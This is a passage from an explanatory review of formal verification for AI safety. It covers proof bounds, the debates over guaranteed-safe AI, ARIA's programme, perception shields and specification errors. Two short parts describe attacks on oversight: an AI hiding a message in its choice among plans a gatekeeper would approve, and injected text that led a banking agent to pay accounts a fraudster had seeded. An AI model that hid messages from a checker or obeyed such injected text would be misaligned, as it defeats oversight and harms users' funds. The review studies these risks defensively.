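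Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling human behaviour by listing what people might do, without assigning probabilities, and having the verifier cover every case, as the motorway proof already does for the driver ahead. This makes the checker refuse too many actions. If a grid model allows for every household switching on every appliance at once, the checker may reject every action.

A model can also fail to be a true over-approximation, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound for this case. Suppose the proof covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system then satisfies the specification in the real world with probability at least

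(1 − ε)^n.

With an error chance of 0.001 per step and 1,000 steps, this is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. So a proof that is certain within the model guarantees rather little outside it. To reach 99 per cent over 1,000 steps, the error chance per step would have to be about 0.00001.

The true figure may be much better than the bound, because a wrong prediction need not cause an accident. But the verifier does not prove ε, so someone has to estimate it, usually from past errors. These can mislead when a more capable policy takes over, because a policy that searches for actions with good predicted results will tend to find actions whose results the model overestimates. An ε measured under the old grid controller may therefore be too low for the new one.

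### Guarantees about a model and guarantees about the world

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to physical machines. For example, engineers used formal verification to rule out failures from bugs in the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their proof did not cover the landing itself or a defective transistor in the computer. By the figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

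Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, accepts that the guarantees concern a model, but replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model may specify only that a machine's temperature is below 50 degrees. If that is true, it is enough to prove that a part which melts at 80 degrees will stay solid. Ranges also help when data is missing. Dickson argues that nobody could measure a human body in enough detail to start a simulation of it, noting that a map of one-millionth of a brain took up 1.4 petabytes. A proof can use upper and lower limits in place of many of these measurements.

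DNA synthesis is a hard test for both positions. Dalrymple and colleagues want synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. According to Dickson, the only precise way to predict how a new virus affects people is to simulate it in a whole human body over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell much simpler than a human one.

Ammann answers that the checker can run a narrower test, comparing every protein the virus encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells and refusing the sequence if any pair might let the virus in. This would also block some useful gene therapies. The over-approximation replaces an impossible simulation with a long list of smaller problems, but each one still needs a reliable model of how two proteins interact. The test also covers only one route to harm. Dickson notes that a sequence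 can do damage without a virus if someone inserts it into human cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

Ammann proposes supplementing the model with a monitor that compares observations with the model's predictions and hands control to a more cautious backup when they differ. Fulton and Platzer's model monitor makes the same comparison, and the filter that steered a simulated car out of a slippery zone shows that this approach can work. It works when the error becomes visible before the damage is done. A car's sensors can reveal a slippery road within a second, but a DNA machine may have delivered its product long before anyone falls ill.

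Dickson also expects any guarantees to cover only short periods. Ammann still considers them useful, because the system can stop at the end of each period unless the verifier approves the next one. In one design, the verifier only has to show, at least two steps ahead, that a simpler backup controller could still return the system to safety.

With an ε of 0.001, the probability that a period of ten steps goes well is at least 99 per cent. But 100 such periods make 1,000 steps, for which the bound is again 37 per cent. Dividing the time into shorter periods does not help by itself, but it does help if the system discovers its errors between periods. If monitoring caught 99 of every 100 model errors in time for the simpler controller to take over, the effective ε would fall to 0.00001, and the bound for 1,000 steps would rise to 99 per cent.

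### Whether the problem has only moved

Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that, even after verification, somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough, so the problem has only been "moved around a bit". Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, would prefer to spend the effort on direct threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or would not happen.

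Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection. They reply that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that may be false, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, but it does not show that a formal model is worth the effort, because a list of threats also makes assumptions explicit and takes far less work.

Moving the problem is worthwhile if it becomes easier. For a car, it moves from a neural network that nobody can read to a few equations that engineers can compare with measurements. For a chatbot that must not spread misinformation, the world model would have to predict how any reader might use any reply, which is harder than the original problem. Ammann proposes the approach for systems that science understands well, such as power grids and supply chains, and does not recommend it for chatbots. Even for well-understood systems,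 engineers need to do threat modelling first, because the equations can only include hazards that someone has thought of, such as ice on the road.

Hatfield-Dodds adds that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is much too large for current verification tools. This is a good argument against trying to prove the network itself safe, but a weaker one against using a gatekeeper, which examines only the network's outputs. Both sides support using several methods, including formal verification, and disagree mainly about how much to expect from it.

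An AI system that is more capable than its users could use its choice among the plans a gatekeeper would approve to pass on a hidden message, or to produce an effect that the world model leaves out. If 1,024 plans would pass the check, the choice of one can carry 10 bits of information. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the proposed solution is the only one. The system can then only give that solution or decline, so its response carries at most one bit. Few practical tasks have only one acceptable solution, so Ammann would also accept a limit on the number of bits.

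### What Rice's theorem rules out

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that such guarantees are impossible in principle for sufficiently general AI. The argument begins with a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. If a property concerns what programs do rather than how their code is written, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the program has that property.

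The proof is short. Suppose someone had a perfect verifier for the property "never uploads the inventory". They could use it to find out whether any given program M ever stops:

1. Write a new program that first runs M without network access and then, if M stops, uploads the inventory.
2. Ask the verifier whether the new program is safe.
3. If it is safe, M never stops. If it is unsafe, M stops.

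Alan Turing had already proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every program, so the perfect verifier cannot exist.

Supporters of formal verification reply that nobody needs to verify every program. Engineers can design systems so that a proof is possible, and reject any system without one. This is a good answer to Rice's theorem, which rules out a verifier that gives the right answer for every program. A sound checker is still possible if people accept over-refusal. Cedar's designers made their language verifiable by leaving out general loops.

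Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search could in principle verify any fixed, finite system. The search may take far too long, since even chess, which is finite, has about 10^44 positions. The paper treats shields and programs that carry their own proofs as legitimate ways around the result, though each gives up some generality, speed or precision. The result is therefore a serious obstacle to verifying an arbitrary general AI from its code, but not to building a checker that people design to be verifiable.

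Systems that rewrite their own programs are harder to verify. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for a broad class of rewriting rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next rewrite will change the program's safety status, and concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behavior has stopped changing.

That conclusion goes further than the theorem. Suppose a program is "safe" if it answers every input. One program answers 5 to every input, and each rewrite raises that number by one. The same rewriting rule disables any program that answers inputs 0 and 1 differently, so rewriting can make a safe program unsafe and the theorem applies. But a one-line induction proves that every version of the first program answers every input, even though the program never stops changing.

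A gatekeeper could likewise demand a proof for each new version of an AI system before it runs. Gumbau Mezquita is right that no general method can always supply the proof in advance, so the gatekeeper would reject some harmless upgrades. How many useful upgrades would pass is an open question, and the theorem does not help answer it.

### How ARIA's programme changed

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funding body, started its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 under David Dalrymple to build tools for this approach. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and thereby help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

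ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), a November interview with Dalrymple, explains the first change of course. ARIA had been about to choose a team to develop specialised AI for writing models and proofs, but it cancelled the selection shortly before applications closed. General models had improved so much faster than expected that Dalrymple thought they would soon acquire many of these abilities anyway. ARIA decided instead to build a broader set of tools that any AI system could use. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

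The second change concerned the gatekeepers. In *Safeguarded AI*, a programme thesis from May 2026, the programme's new director, Ammann, writes that a timely international consensus on them has become less likely. The programme has moved the £18 million originally meant for specialised AI into tools, and it now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. HACMS, an American defence research programme, provides some evidence that this can work. Its formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

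This is a sensible response to events, but it gives up much of what Dalrymple and colleagues promised in their 2024 proposal. They wanted developers to carry the burden of proof once a system passed a certain level of risk. Without that requirement, the tools protect only those who choose to use them, and a developer who finds a gatekeeper inconvenient can leave it out.

Machines can check the proofs, so as verification grows, Ammann writes in the thesis, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". People need to examine those specs and assumptions most carefully, so the programme includes work on how to obtain them.

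### From people's wishes to a specification

*Elicitation* comes first. Ammann wants tools that help people state their goals, requirements and assumptions, including knowledge they have never put into words or that is spread across several groups. For a power grid, for example, a hospital manager may ask only that the power stay on, assuming that the backup generators will cover any gap. An engineer may know that the generators take ten seconds to start. A good specification needs both pieces of information.

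*Auditing* lets people test a draft. The software would look for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and present them in a form that people can judge. For example, a limit of one blackout per century permits a blackout that lasts a month. Few people would notice this in a formula, but anyone shown the case could say whether it was acceptable.

People will still disagree, so the programme also needs *aggregation*. Ammann plans to support deliberation among diverse groups about acceptable risks, and to study mathematical bargaining methods for combining their preferences. The best-known method, from the economist John Nash, multiplies the groups' gains under each option over what they would have without an agreement, and selects the option with the largest product.

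Suppose that a stricter limit on blackouts makes electricity more expensive. Households care more about the price and hospitals more about reliability. Their gains from an automated grid controller might be as follows:

| Limit | Households | Hospitals | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One blackout in 20 years | 9 | 2 | 18 |
| One blackout in 100 years | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| One blackout in 500 years | 2 | 8 | 16 |

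Multiplying the gains selects one blackout in 100 years, while adding them would give a tie between the first two options. With multiplication, the choice also stays the same if one group's gains are all doubled, so nobody has to decide how a household's unit of gain compares with a hospital's.

The result depends on what each group could achieve alone. If the hospitals could gain 4 without an agreement by buying better generators, the middle option would bring them only 1 more and the strictest option 4 more. The products would then be 6 and 8, so the strictest limit would win. (The loosest would leave the hospitals worse off than no agreement.) Groups with good alternatives therefore get more of what they want, which the public may not consider fair.

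The thesis treats all this as an open challenge and does not commit to a method. Its stated aim is a specification that is "something defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". Someone still has to decide who counts as affected, how to measure their gains, and who may reopen the decision.

The public, or a regulator acting for it, must also be able to rely on the finished proof. Ammann notes that people who did not produce a proof need good reason to believe that it applies to the system in front of them. Cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware could help with this, and a *zero-knowledge proof* could show that a system meets a requirement without revealing how the system works.

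### The falling cost of proof

In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that strong guarantees for even fairly simple properties of software took a lot of highly specialised work. They expected AI to take over much of this work, and in mathematics it has done so. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which the company's model Claude wrote in Lean. In October Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its human proof fills about 15,000 pages. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, then reported a second proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by a team of 1,000 agents.

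| Proof | Time | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem, September | 11 days | 13 million |
| Finite simple groups, October | 24 days | 43.1 million |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, November | 28.7 hours | about 1.9 million |

The November run also produced only a third as much text as the September one. Its agents started with 47 lemmas that the earlier project had proved, but no researcher directed them.

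No one will read 43 million lines of Lean, so these proofs are at level 9 rather than level 10. Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 enough, pointing out that a few hundred lines of code can suffice to check a proof and that people can inspect those lines. Machine checking can also be stricter than human review. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that the project found a problem in a published argument for one of the required theorems and had to prove the theorem another way.

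These results settle part of the dispute with Dickson, who expected AI to help prove theorems but saw much less reason to think it would soon help with models and specifications. Dickson was right about theorems, and the effort of producing a proof is now a much weaker objection to guaranteed safe AI than it was in 2024.

The second point stands, because neither theorem needed a new specification. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, and mathematicians have agreed for centuries on what it means. Zhang and colleagues gave their agents the theorem, 59 intermediate statements and the definitions these statements used. The agents did not have to find out what anyone wanted, or whether the definitions matched anything outside mathematics.

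A specification for a power grid has to define a blackout. If the definition leaves out interruptions of a few seconds, agents may quickly produce a valid proof that a grid meets the specification even though it repeatedly cuts power to a hospital's ventilators. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that convenient measures of harm can stop tracking harm once a powerful system optimises for them, so even a definition that has worked well for human operators may need to be more exact for an AI controller. Researchers have separately measured how often people and language models make mistakes when they turn requirements into formulas.

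Haste is a risk even in mathematics. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome AI's success at proving theorems but are deeply concerned by calls to formalise everything as quickly as possible. They write that formalising mathematics badly will waste resources at best and more probably do lasting damage.

Proofs that take little work can still make specifications better, because people can try several drafts. They can see what follows from each one and revise it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could also search for cases in which two drafts give different results, as Cedar's solver already does for permissions. Such a search might show that a two-second interruption counts as a blackout under one draft but not the other. The people who depend on the grid would then have to decide which definition they want.

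## Can the checker tell which state the system is in?

A checker can read the payee from a bank transfer request, but a car's camera provides only pixels. Safety rules refer to distances, positions and people, while a policy trained *end to end* turns pixels directly into actions without having to compute, for example, the distance to the car ahead. Another component has to work these out from the image before a checker can apply a rule, and its mistakes carry over into the verdict. This is an instance of *symbol grounding*, the general problem of connecting a symbol in a formula, such as d for the distance to a wall, with the thing it stands for.

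### Finding the hazards in the image

In 2020 Hunt and colleagues made a first attempt to enforce formally proved rules on policies that learn from images. Earlier methods read exact positions from the simulator's memory, which a real robot can't do.

Their checker has two parts. An *object detector* ψ takes an image s and returns the positions of the objects that matter for safety. A monitor φ, which they derived from proofs like the one for the braking rule, takes these positions and a proposed action. The whole checker is therefore φ(ψ(s), a), and it works as follows:

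1. The policy looks at the image and proposes an action.
2. The detector finds the hazards in the same image.
3. The monitor accepts or refuses the action, given the hazards' positions.
4. After a refusal, the system picks at random one of the actions that the monitor accepts.

Choosing the fallback at random helps the agent learn. If a refused action always led to the same fallback, the agent couldn't tell the two apart and would have no reason to stop proposing the refused one.

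The detector needs very little data. Hunt and colleagues used one picture of each object and one background, and made training images by pasting the objects onto the background at random positions and angles. Besides the agent, the detector has to recognize only the hazards. In one task, the agent collects Xs and avoids Os, so the detector locates the agent and the Os, and the policy learns about the Xs from the image.

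Hunt and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary learner on four simulated tasks. The figures are medians of at least four runs.

| Task | Unsafe actions in training, ordinary learner | Unsafe actions, with checker | Final reward, ordinary learner | Final reward, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting Xs, avoiding Os | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Following a car | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
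| Reaching a goal among obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Clearing up messes among obstacles | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

In the last task, the reward encourages unsafe behaviour because hitting an obstacle scatters new messes that the agent is rewarded for clearing up. The checker prevented this behaviour, and it didn't reduce the reward much in any of the tasks. But the images were simple. The objects never changed size, and the detector was trained on the same objects and background that appeared in the tasks.

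### The assumption about the detector

Hunt and colleagues prove that every state in a run is safe if four assumptions hold:

- The detector places every relevant object within a distance ε of its true position.
- The system starts in a safe state, and after safe actions it always has another safe action available.
- The model of the surroundings allows every change that can really happen.
- The model of the agent allows everything that the agent's actions can really do.

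Engineers need the last three assumptions even when they know the exact state. The first concerns a neural network, and Hunt and colleagues assume it without proof. Strictly, their theorem establishes that the positions reported by the detector are always safe. Whether the real positions are safe depends on ε.

At 10 m/s, the braking rule with its 1-metre margin accepts coasting for half a second if the detector reports a distance of more than 16 metres. Suppose the wall is 14 metres away but the detector reports 17. The checker accepts, and the vehicle coasts for 5 metres. It then needs 10 metres to stop but has only 9, so it crashes even though the proof of the braking rule contains no mistake. If it had braked at once, it would have stopped 4 metres from the wall.

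A larger margin would cover that error, but no margin helps when the detector misses an object. This detector reports an object only where its network gives a probability of at least 0.5. If a pedestrian scores 0.4, the monitor judges the action as if the pedestrian were not there.

Hunt and colleagues call their assumptions "mild and reasonable for most practical systems". This is too generous for the detector, because networks that find objects in photographs miss some of them. They also write that absolute safety with untrusted perception is "epistemologically challenging", and suggest testing detectors against deliberately misleading images as a next step.

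Much of the later work replaces the assumed ε with a measured one. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) studies an automatic landing system for aircraft. A *perception contract* limits the difference between the aircraft's true and estimated position, and the method searches for the environmental conditions in which this limit is enough for a safe landing. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) uses data to learn a set around each estimate that contains the true value with high probability. A quadcopter landed safely on its pad when its controller used these sets, but failed when the controller used only the estimates. Such measurements are much better than an assumption, but they apply only to conditions like those in which the researchers collected the data.

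### States that share a latent

A detector at least outputs a position that someone can compare with the true one. Latent safety filters instead judge actions from a world model's compressed version of the image (the latent), which may leave out the hazard. The encoder learns to make the next latent predictable, and it can do this well while dropping details that matter for safety.

Suppose a block lies in a robot's path in state x and off to one side in state x′, and the encoder turns both images into the same latent z. The checker computes φ(z, a), so it gives the same verdict on action a in both states. If a is unsafe in x and safe in x′, that verdict must be wrong in one of them. More labels or a better classifier can't help, because z doesn't distinguish the two states. A second encoder that works from the original image could recover the block's position, but only if the camera captured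 it.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, which Mootz, Amani and Akhavian published in November 2026, shows how to estimate from recorded data how conservative this makes a filter. Latents vary continuously, so two recorded moments almost never have exactly the same latent. Mootz and colleagues therefore group recorded transitions with similar latents and similar actions into *cells*. The *overlap* is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

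Imagine 120 transitions in three cells:

| Cell | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 5 |
| C | 10 | 15 |

A checker that gives one verdict per cell must refuse cells B and C to stop all 20 unsafe transitions. It then also refuses 40 of the 100 safe ones, so the overlap is 40 per cent. If it accepted B, it would refuse only 10 per cent of the safe transitions but let through 5 of the 20 unsafe ones.

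The general proof follows the same steps. Let cell j contain a_j safe and b_j unsafe transitions.

1. A checker that accepts no unsafe transition in the data must refuse every cell with b_j ≥ 1.
2. It therefore refuses at least the sum of a_j over those cells.
3. Dividing by the total number of safe transitions gives the overlap, so the checker refuses at least this share of them.

A checker that refuses exactly those cells reaches the minimum, so the bound can't be improved.

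The overlap depends on cell size. If every cell held a single transition, the overlap would be zero for any latent, however poor. The overlap is therefore useful for comparing latents at the same resolution, but it is not an absolute measure of quality. It also doesn't limit a classifier that can give different verdicts within a cell.

### Three ways to use the safety labels

Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three existing designs. In a simulated maze, a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. Each run has a block in a random place, and only the camera can detect the block. Each action is a series of five pushes. An action is a hazard if the pushes, or the braking that follows, make the ball touch the block or a wall.

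All three designs use the same planner but use the safety labels differently. The first trains a classifier on the latent of a finished world model. The second adds the labels to the world model's own training. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate, smaller encoder on the labels only. Mootz and colleagues set all three filters to accept about 2 per cent of hazards, to compare how many safe actions each refused.

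They also made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. A filter separates a pair if it classifies the action correctly in both scenes. All figures are percentages.

| Source of the latent | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Pairs separated | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
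| Finished world model | 96–97 | 30.2 | 15.3 | 0 | 39 |
| World model trained with labels | 94–96 | 31.8 | 11.6 | 10 | 32 |
| Separate encoder | 44–46 | 16.1 | 2.9 | 86 | 72 |

The filter on the finished world model gave the same verdict for both scenes in every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. The block was visible in the images, but the model's latent representation did not include it.

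With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did with no filter. The share of runs that ended against a wall fell from 37 per cent without a filter to 6 per cent, and the share that ended against the block fell from 11 to 1 per cent.

Adding labels to the world model's training helped surprisingly little. Mootz and colleagues report only one training run of that design, with one weighting of the labels, so other settings might do better. The refusals also depend on how easily a small classifier can learn from its input. The same classifier refused 25.9 per cent of safe actions when it received the exact positions of the ball and the block, more than it did with the separate encoder. Still, the scene pairs are convincing evidence that a world model that is good for planning can be useless for detecting a particular hazard.

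### Conformal calibration

Mootz and colleagues used *conformal calibration* to give the three filters the same miss rate. Each filter gives a proposed action a danger score and refuses it if the score reaches a threshold. For example, the designers might want the filter to accept at most 5 per cent of hazards.

1. They set aside 199 recorded hazards that played no part in training.
2. They compute the 199 scores and sort them from lowest to highest.
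3. They take the 10th smallest score as the threshold.

A new hazard brings the total to 200. If it is the same kind of event as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200. The filter accepts it only if its score is below the threshold, which puts it among the lowest 10. The probability that the filter accepts it is therefore at most 10/200, or 5 per cent. With n hazards and a target of δ, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down.

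This works for any score and needs no assumptions about how the network behaves. A filter with a bad score still meets the target, though it usually blocks more of the safe actions.

The argument requires *exchangeability*, which means that all orderings of the 200 hazards are equally likely. This is true if the hazards come independently from the same source and the designers fixed the score beforehand. In the maze, the recorded hazards came from random actions, but a planner doesn't act at random. Mootz and colleagues leave planned actions for future work. A policy that is still learning is harder to cover, because its behaviour keeps changing. If some hazards bring a high reward and pass the filter, the policy may learn to seek them out.

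Even when exchangeability holds, the 5 per cent is an average over all kinds of hazard, so it can hide a much higher rate for one kind. In the maze, the filter on the finished world model accepted only 1.8 per cent of all hazards, as intended, but 15.3 per cent of those that the block caused. Most hazards involved the walls, which never move, so the filter could recognise them from the ball's position.

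The 5 per cent is also an average over the sets of hazards the designers might have recorded. With an unlucky set of 199 hazards, the filter's true miss rate could be 7 or 8 per cent. Lower targets require more data because k must be at least 1. A target of 5 per cent requires 19 recorded hazards, but a target of one in a million requires 999,999, which is more real crashes than anyone will record.

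### Shields that remember earlier readings

A single image may leave the state unclear, but the system's earlier actions and observations can narrow it down. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, built a shield that tracks every state consistent with this history. It allows an action only if the system can still be kept safe afterward, whichever of these states it is actually in. The shield is sound if the engineers' model includes every possible transition and observation, but the engineers don't need to know how likely each one is.

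A shield that allows for every state the system might be in refuses more actions. Suppose the motorboat above the weir is in thick fog. Steering downstream is acceptable in stretch 1 but not in stretch 2. The boat steers upstream from stretch 2, but a surge may have held it there. Because the boat could be in either stretch, the shield refuses to let it steer downstream. Steering upstream again leaves the same two possibilities, so the shield will keep refusing until the fog lifts. But if surges come in 1 per cent of minutes, the chance that the boat is still in stretch 2 after three minutes of steering upstream is one in a million.

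In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) leave out unlikely states by applying conformal calibration to the perception network, which then returns a set of states instead of a single one. The set contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 99 per cent, and the shield accepts an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. They tested this on a simulated robot that follows the centreline of a taxiway, with 15 possible combinations of position and heading. Raising the probability made the robot leave the taxiway less often, but the sets grew and the shield more often had no action it could accept.

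The 99 per cent applies to the positions an agent visits before it has a shield. Adding the shield changes those positions, so the figure does not yet lead to a guarantee about the actions. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new data with the shield in place, recalibrating and repeating, but they leave open whether this would produce the guarantee.

### Intervals for how often perception errs

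*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) distinguishes two ways that conditions in use can differ from the recorded data. The system may visit different states (*control-based shift*), or the same state may produce different readings, for example because the light has changed (*deployment shift*).

The method deals with control-based shift by estimating, separately for each true state, how often the network gives each reading. These rates don't depend on how often the system visits that state. Because the data are limited, the method estimates each rate as an interval. As the system moves, the shield uses these intervals to track the highest and lowest probability that the system is in each state.

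In one of their examples, the system is in state 1 or state 2, and the probability of state 1 is somewhere between 40 and 60 per cent. The network now gives a reading that occurs in 70 to 90 per cent of cases in state 1 and in 20 to 40 per cent of cases in state 2. By Bayes' rule, the lowest possible probability of state 1 is now

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.28 / 0.52 ≈ 54 per cent,

and the highest is about 87 per cent. Suppose an action is safe only in state 1, and the shield requires a probability of at least β = 60 per cent that an action is safe. The shield refuses this action, because the lowest value is 54 per cent. A shield that used only the middle of each interval would calculate 73 per cent and accept it.

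All the intervals contain the true rates with a chosen probability over the data the engineers collected. If they do, the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least (βγ)^H, where γ is the lowest probability that an action acceptable in the true state keeps the system safe for one step.

This bound falls quickly as the number of steps grows. In the experiments γ was 1, so with β = 0.95 the guarantee over 20 steps was only 36 per cent. In one test at this setting, the simulated aircraft avoided failure in 66 per cent of runs. To guarantee 99 per cent over 20 steps, β would have to be about 0.9995, and a shield that strict would probably block almost every action.

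That test used recorded errors from a network that guides aircraft along a runway. The table shows each shield at the setting with the fewest failures, as percentages of 200 runs. A run counts as blocked if the shield had no action left to accept.

| What the shield uses | Failed | Blocked | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest reading only | 8.5 | 91.5 | 0 |
| List of possible states (Carr and colleagues) | 9 | 91 | 0 |
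| History, with one estimate per rate | 35.5 | 15.5 | 49 |
| History, with intervals | 25.5 | 21.5 | 53 |

The intervals clearly help, but the aircraft still leaves its permitted range in a quarter of runs, which is not safe. Scarbro and Mangal think much of this problem comes from the readings, since a shield can't recover information the sensor never supplied. When readings nearly identified the state, as in a pole-balancing task, all the shields they could run completed about 98 per cent of runs, and the intervals made no real difference.

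They also compared their method with the conformal shield on simulated taxiing data. At its most cautious setting, the conformal shield failed in 12.5 per cent of runs and blocked 85.5 per cent. At its least cautious setting, it failed in 75 per cent and blocked none. At the setting with the fewest failures, the interval shield failed in 32 per cent and blocked 46 per cent.

### New weather

Scarbro and Mangal tested changed conditions by searching for the most harmful error rates that the intervals allowed. On the runway task, the interval shield's lowest failure rate rose only from 25.5 to 27 per cent. Small errors in the engineers' estimates of these rates therefore have little effect on the shield's performance.

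A guarantee based on images taken in clear weather may not hold in rain. Suppose a network misreads a certain position in 50 of 1,000 images taken on clear days. The 95 per cent interval for the error rate runs from about 4 to 6.5 per cent. If the network misreads 20 per cent of images in rain, the true rate is far outside that interval and the guarantee no longer applies. Collecting more images on clear days makes the problem worse. With 5,000 errors in 100,000 images, the interval shrinks to between 4.9 and 5.1 per cent, so the shield treats the error rate as more certain even though the extra images provide no information about rain.

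Conformal calibration has the same weakness, because readings in rain are not exchangeable with readings on clear days. The comparison of the two shields assumed that conditions would not change in this way, so it can't show which shield would fail first if they did. Engineers can record data in rain, fog and darkness, but they have to think of each condition in advance.

### Proving a bound for perception

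Engineers could settle the matter by proving that, for every image the camera could take under stated conditions, the estimated position is within an error bound ε of the true one. They could then use ε as the margin in the braking rule, and the first assumption in Hunt and colleagues' theorem would be proved. In 2026 two groups published proofs of this kind for flat objects of known shape, such as road signs and runway markings.

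Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026), in *Perception with Guarantees*, compute a set of camera positions and angles that must contain the true one.

1. Before use, they divide all the positions and angles under consideration into boxes.
2. For each box, they calculate every pixel that the sign could cover from anywhere in the box.
3. When an image arrives, they discard each box from which the sign could not have produced it.
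4. They narrow the remaining boxes by checking where the sign's corners can be.

A checker could then accept an action only if it is safe for every position in the set. The set always contained the true position in tests on 138 real images of a road sign and on simulated runway images, 100 for each of three markings.

After simple noise removal, the set for the real images filled an average of 1.2 per cent of the space under consideration. That space has six dimensions, three for position and three for angle, so if the method narrowed all six equally, each range would still be almost half as wide as before. The distance to the sign, which could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5 metres, would remain uncertain by nearly half a metre. Each image also took about two seconds to process, and a car at 20 m/s covers 40 metres in that time. Faster code and graphics processors should shorten the processing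 time.

Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, bound the error of a neural network that estimates the camera's position and angles, together called its *pose*. They test the network on a regular grid of poses and prove that its error anywhere in the region is at most

(δ + η)(L₁L₂ + 1) + e.

Here e is the largest error on the grid and η is the grid's spacing. Two poses that produce the same image can differ by at most δ. L₁ limits how fast the image changes with the pose, and L₂ limits how fast the network's estimate changes with the image. Every pose is close to a tested one, so its image and estimate can't differ much from those of the tested pose. If δ and η are both 1 centimetre, L₁L₂ is 4 and e is 3 centimetres, the bound is 2 × 5 + 3 = 13 centimetres.

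This argument has two weaknesses. Santa Cruz and colleagues estimate δ from a sample of poses, so they may miss a pair that lies further apart. The proof also needs a finite L₁, but strictly none exists, because their images are black and white and the smallest movement can flip a pixel. The proof would need an extra allowance for such jumps.

Both methods assume that the whole sign is visible and that image noise stays within a fixed limit. Ladner and colleagues used experiments to set their limit for the real images at 1 per cent of the pixels. Snow on the sign could break either assumption, so engineers would still need a way to detect when the proof's assumptions no longer hold.

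*Abstract Rendering* (2025) goes beyond flat signs to three-dimensional scenes reconstructed from photographs. It calculates limits on every image a camera could take while moving through a range of positions. These limits could help to verify a detector in a mapped warehouse, provided the reconstruction is accurate and nothing has moved since. Pedestrian detectors are much harder to verify, and their ε is still an estimate. Unlike runway markings, which an airport can paint to a standard pattern, pedestrians have no fixed shape and may be partly hidden behind a parked car.

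## Does the formal rule say what its authors meant?

Even if a car could detect every pedestrian, its safety checker could still apply the wrong rule. A proof that the checker follows its rule does not show that the rule is right. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, warns that a verifier working from the wrong formula can give false assurance by reporting no violation in an unsafe plan.

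### Four ways for a rule to be wrong

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) turns written rules into formal ones for simulated software agents and contains examples of four different faults.

A specification can leave out a hazard. An online shop's written rules allowed the agent to send a refund only to the original payment method or a gift card. The formal rules omitted this restriction, so the checker accepted refunds to other cards.

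A rule can also test for a proxy, something that usually accompanies harm but is not the harm itself. One rule for a bank's agent refuses payments to any account that the user has not named and that does not appear in the transaction history. A fraudster could get around this rule by sending the user a small sum, which puts the fraudster's account into the history, and then getting the agent to pay a large sum to that account. The attacks in the tests could not add entries to the history, but some succeeded by using accounts already in it. In 11 of 140 attacks on an agent running Llama 3.3 70B, the agent followed injected text and sent payments to such accounts, for a total of $41,250. A learning policy could also find such gaps without any attacker.

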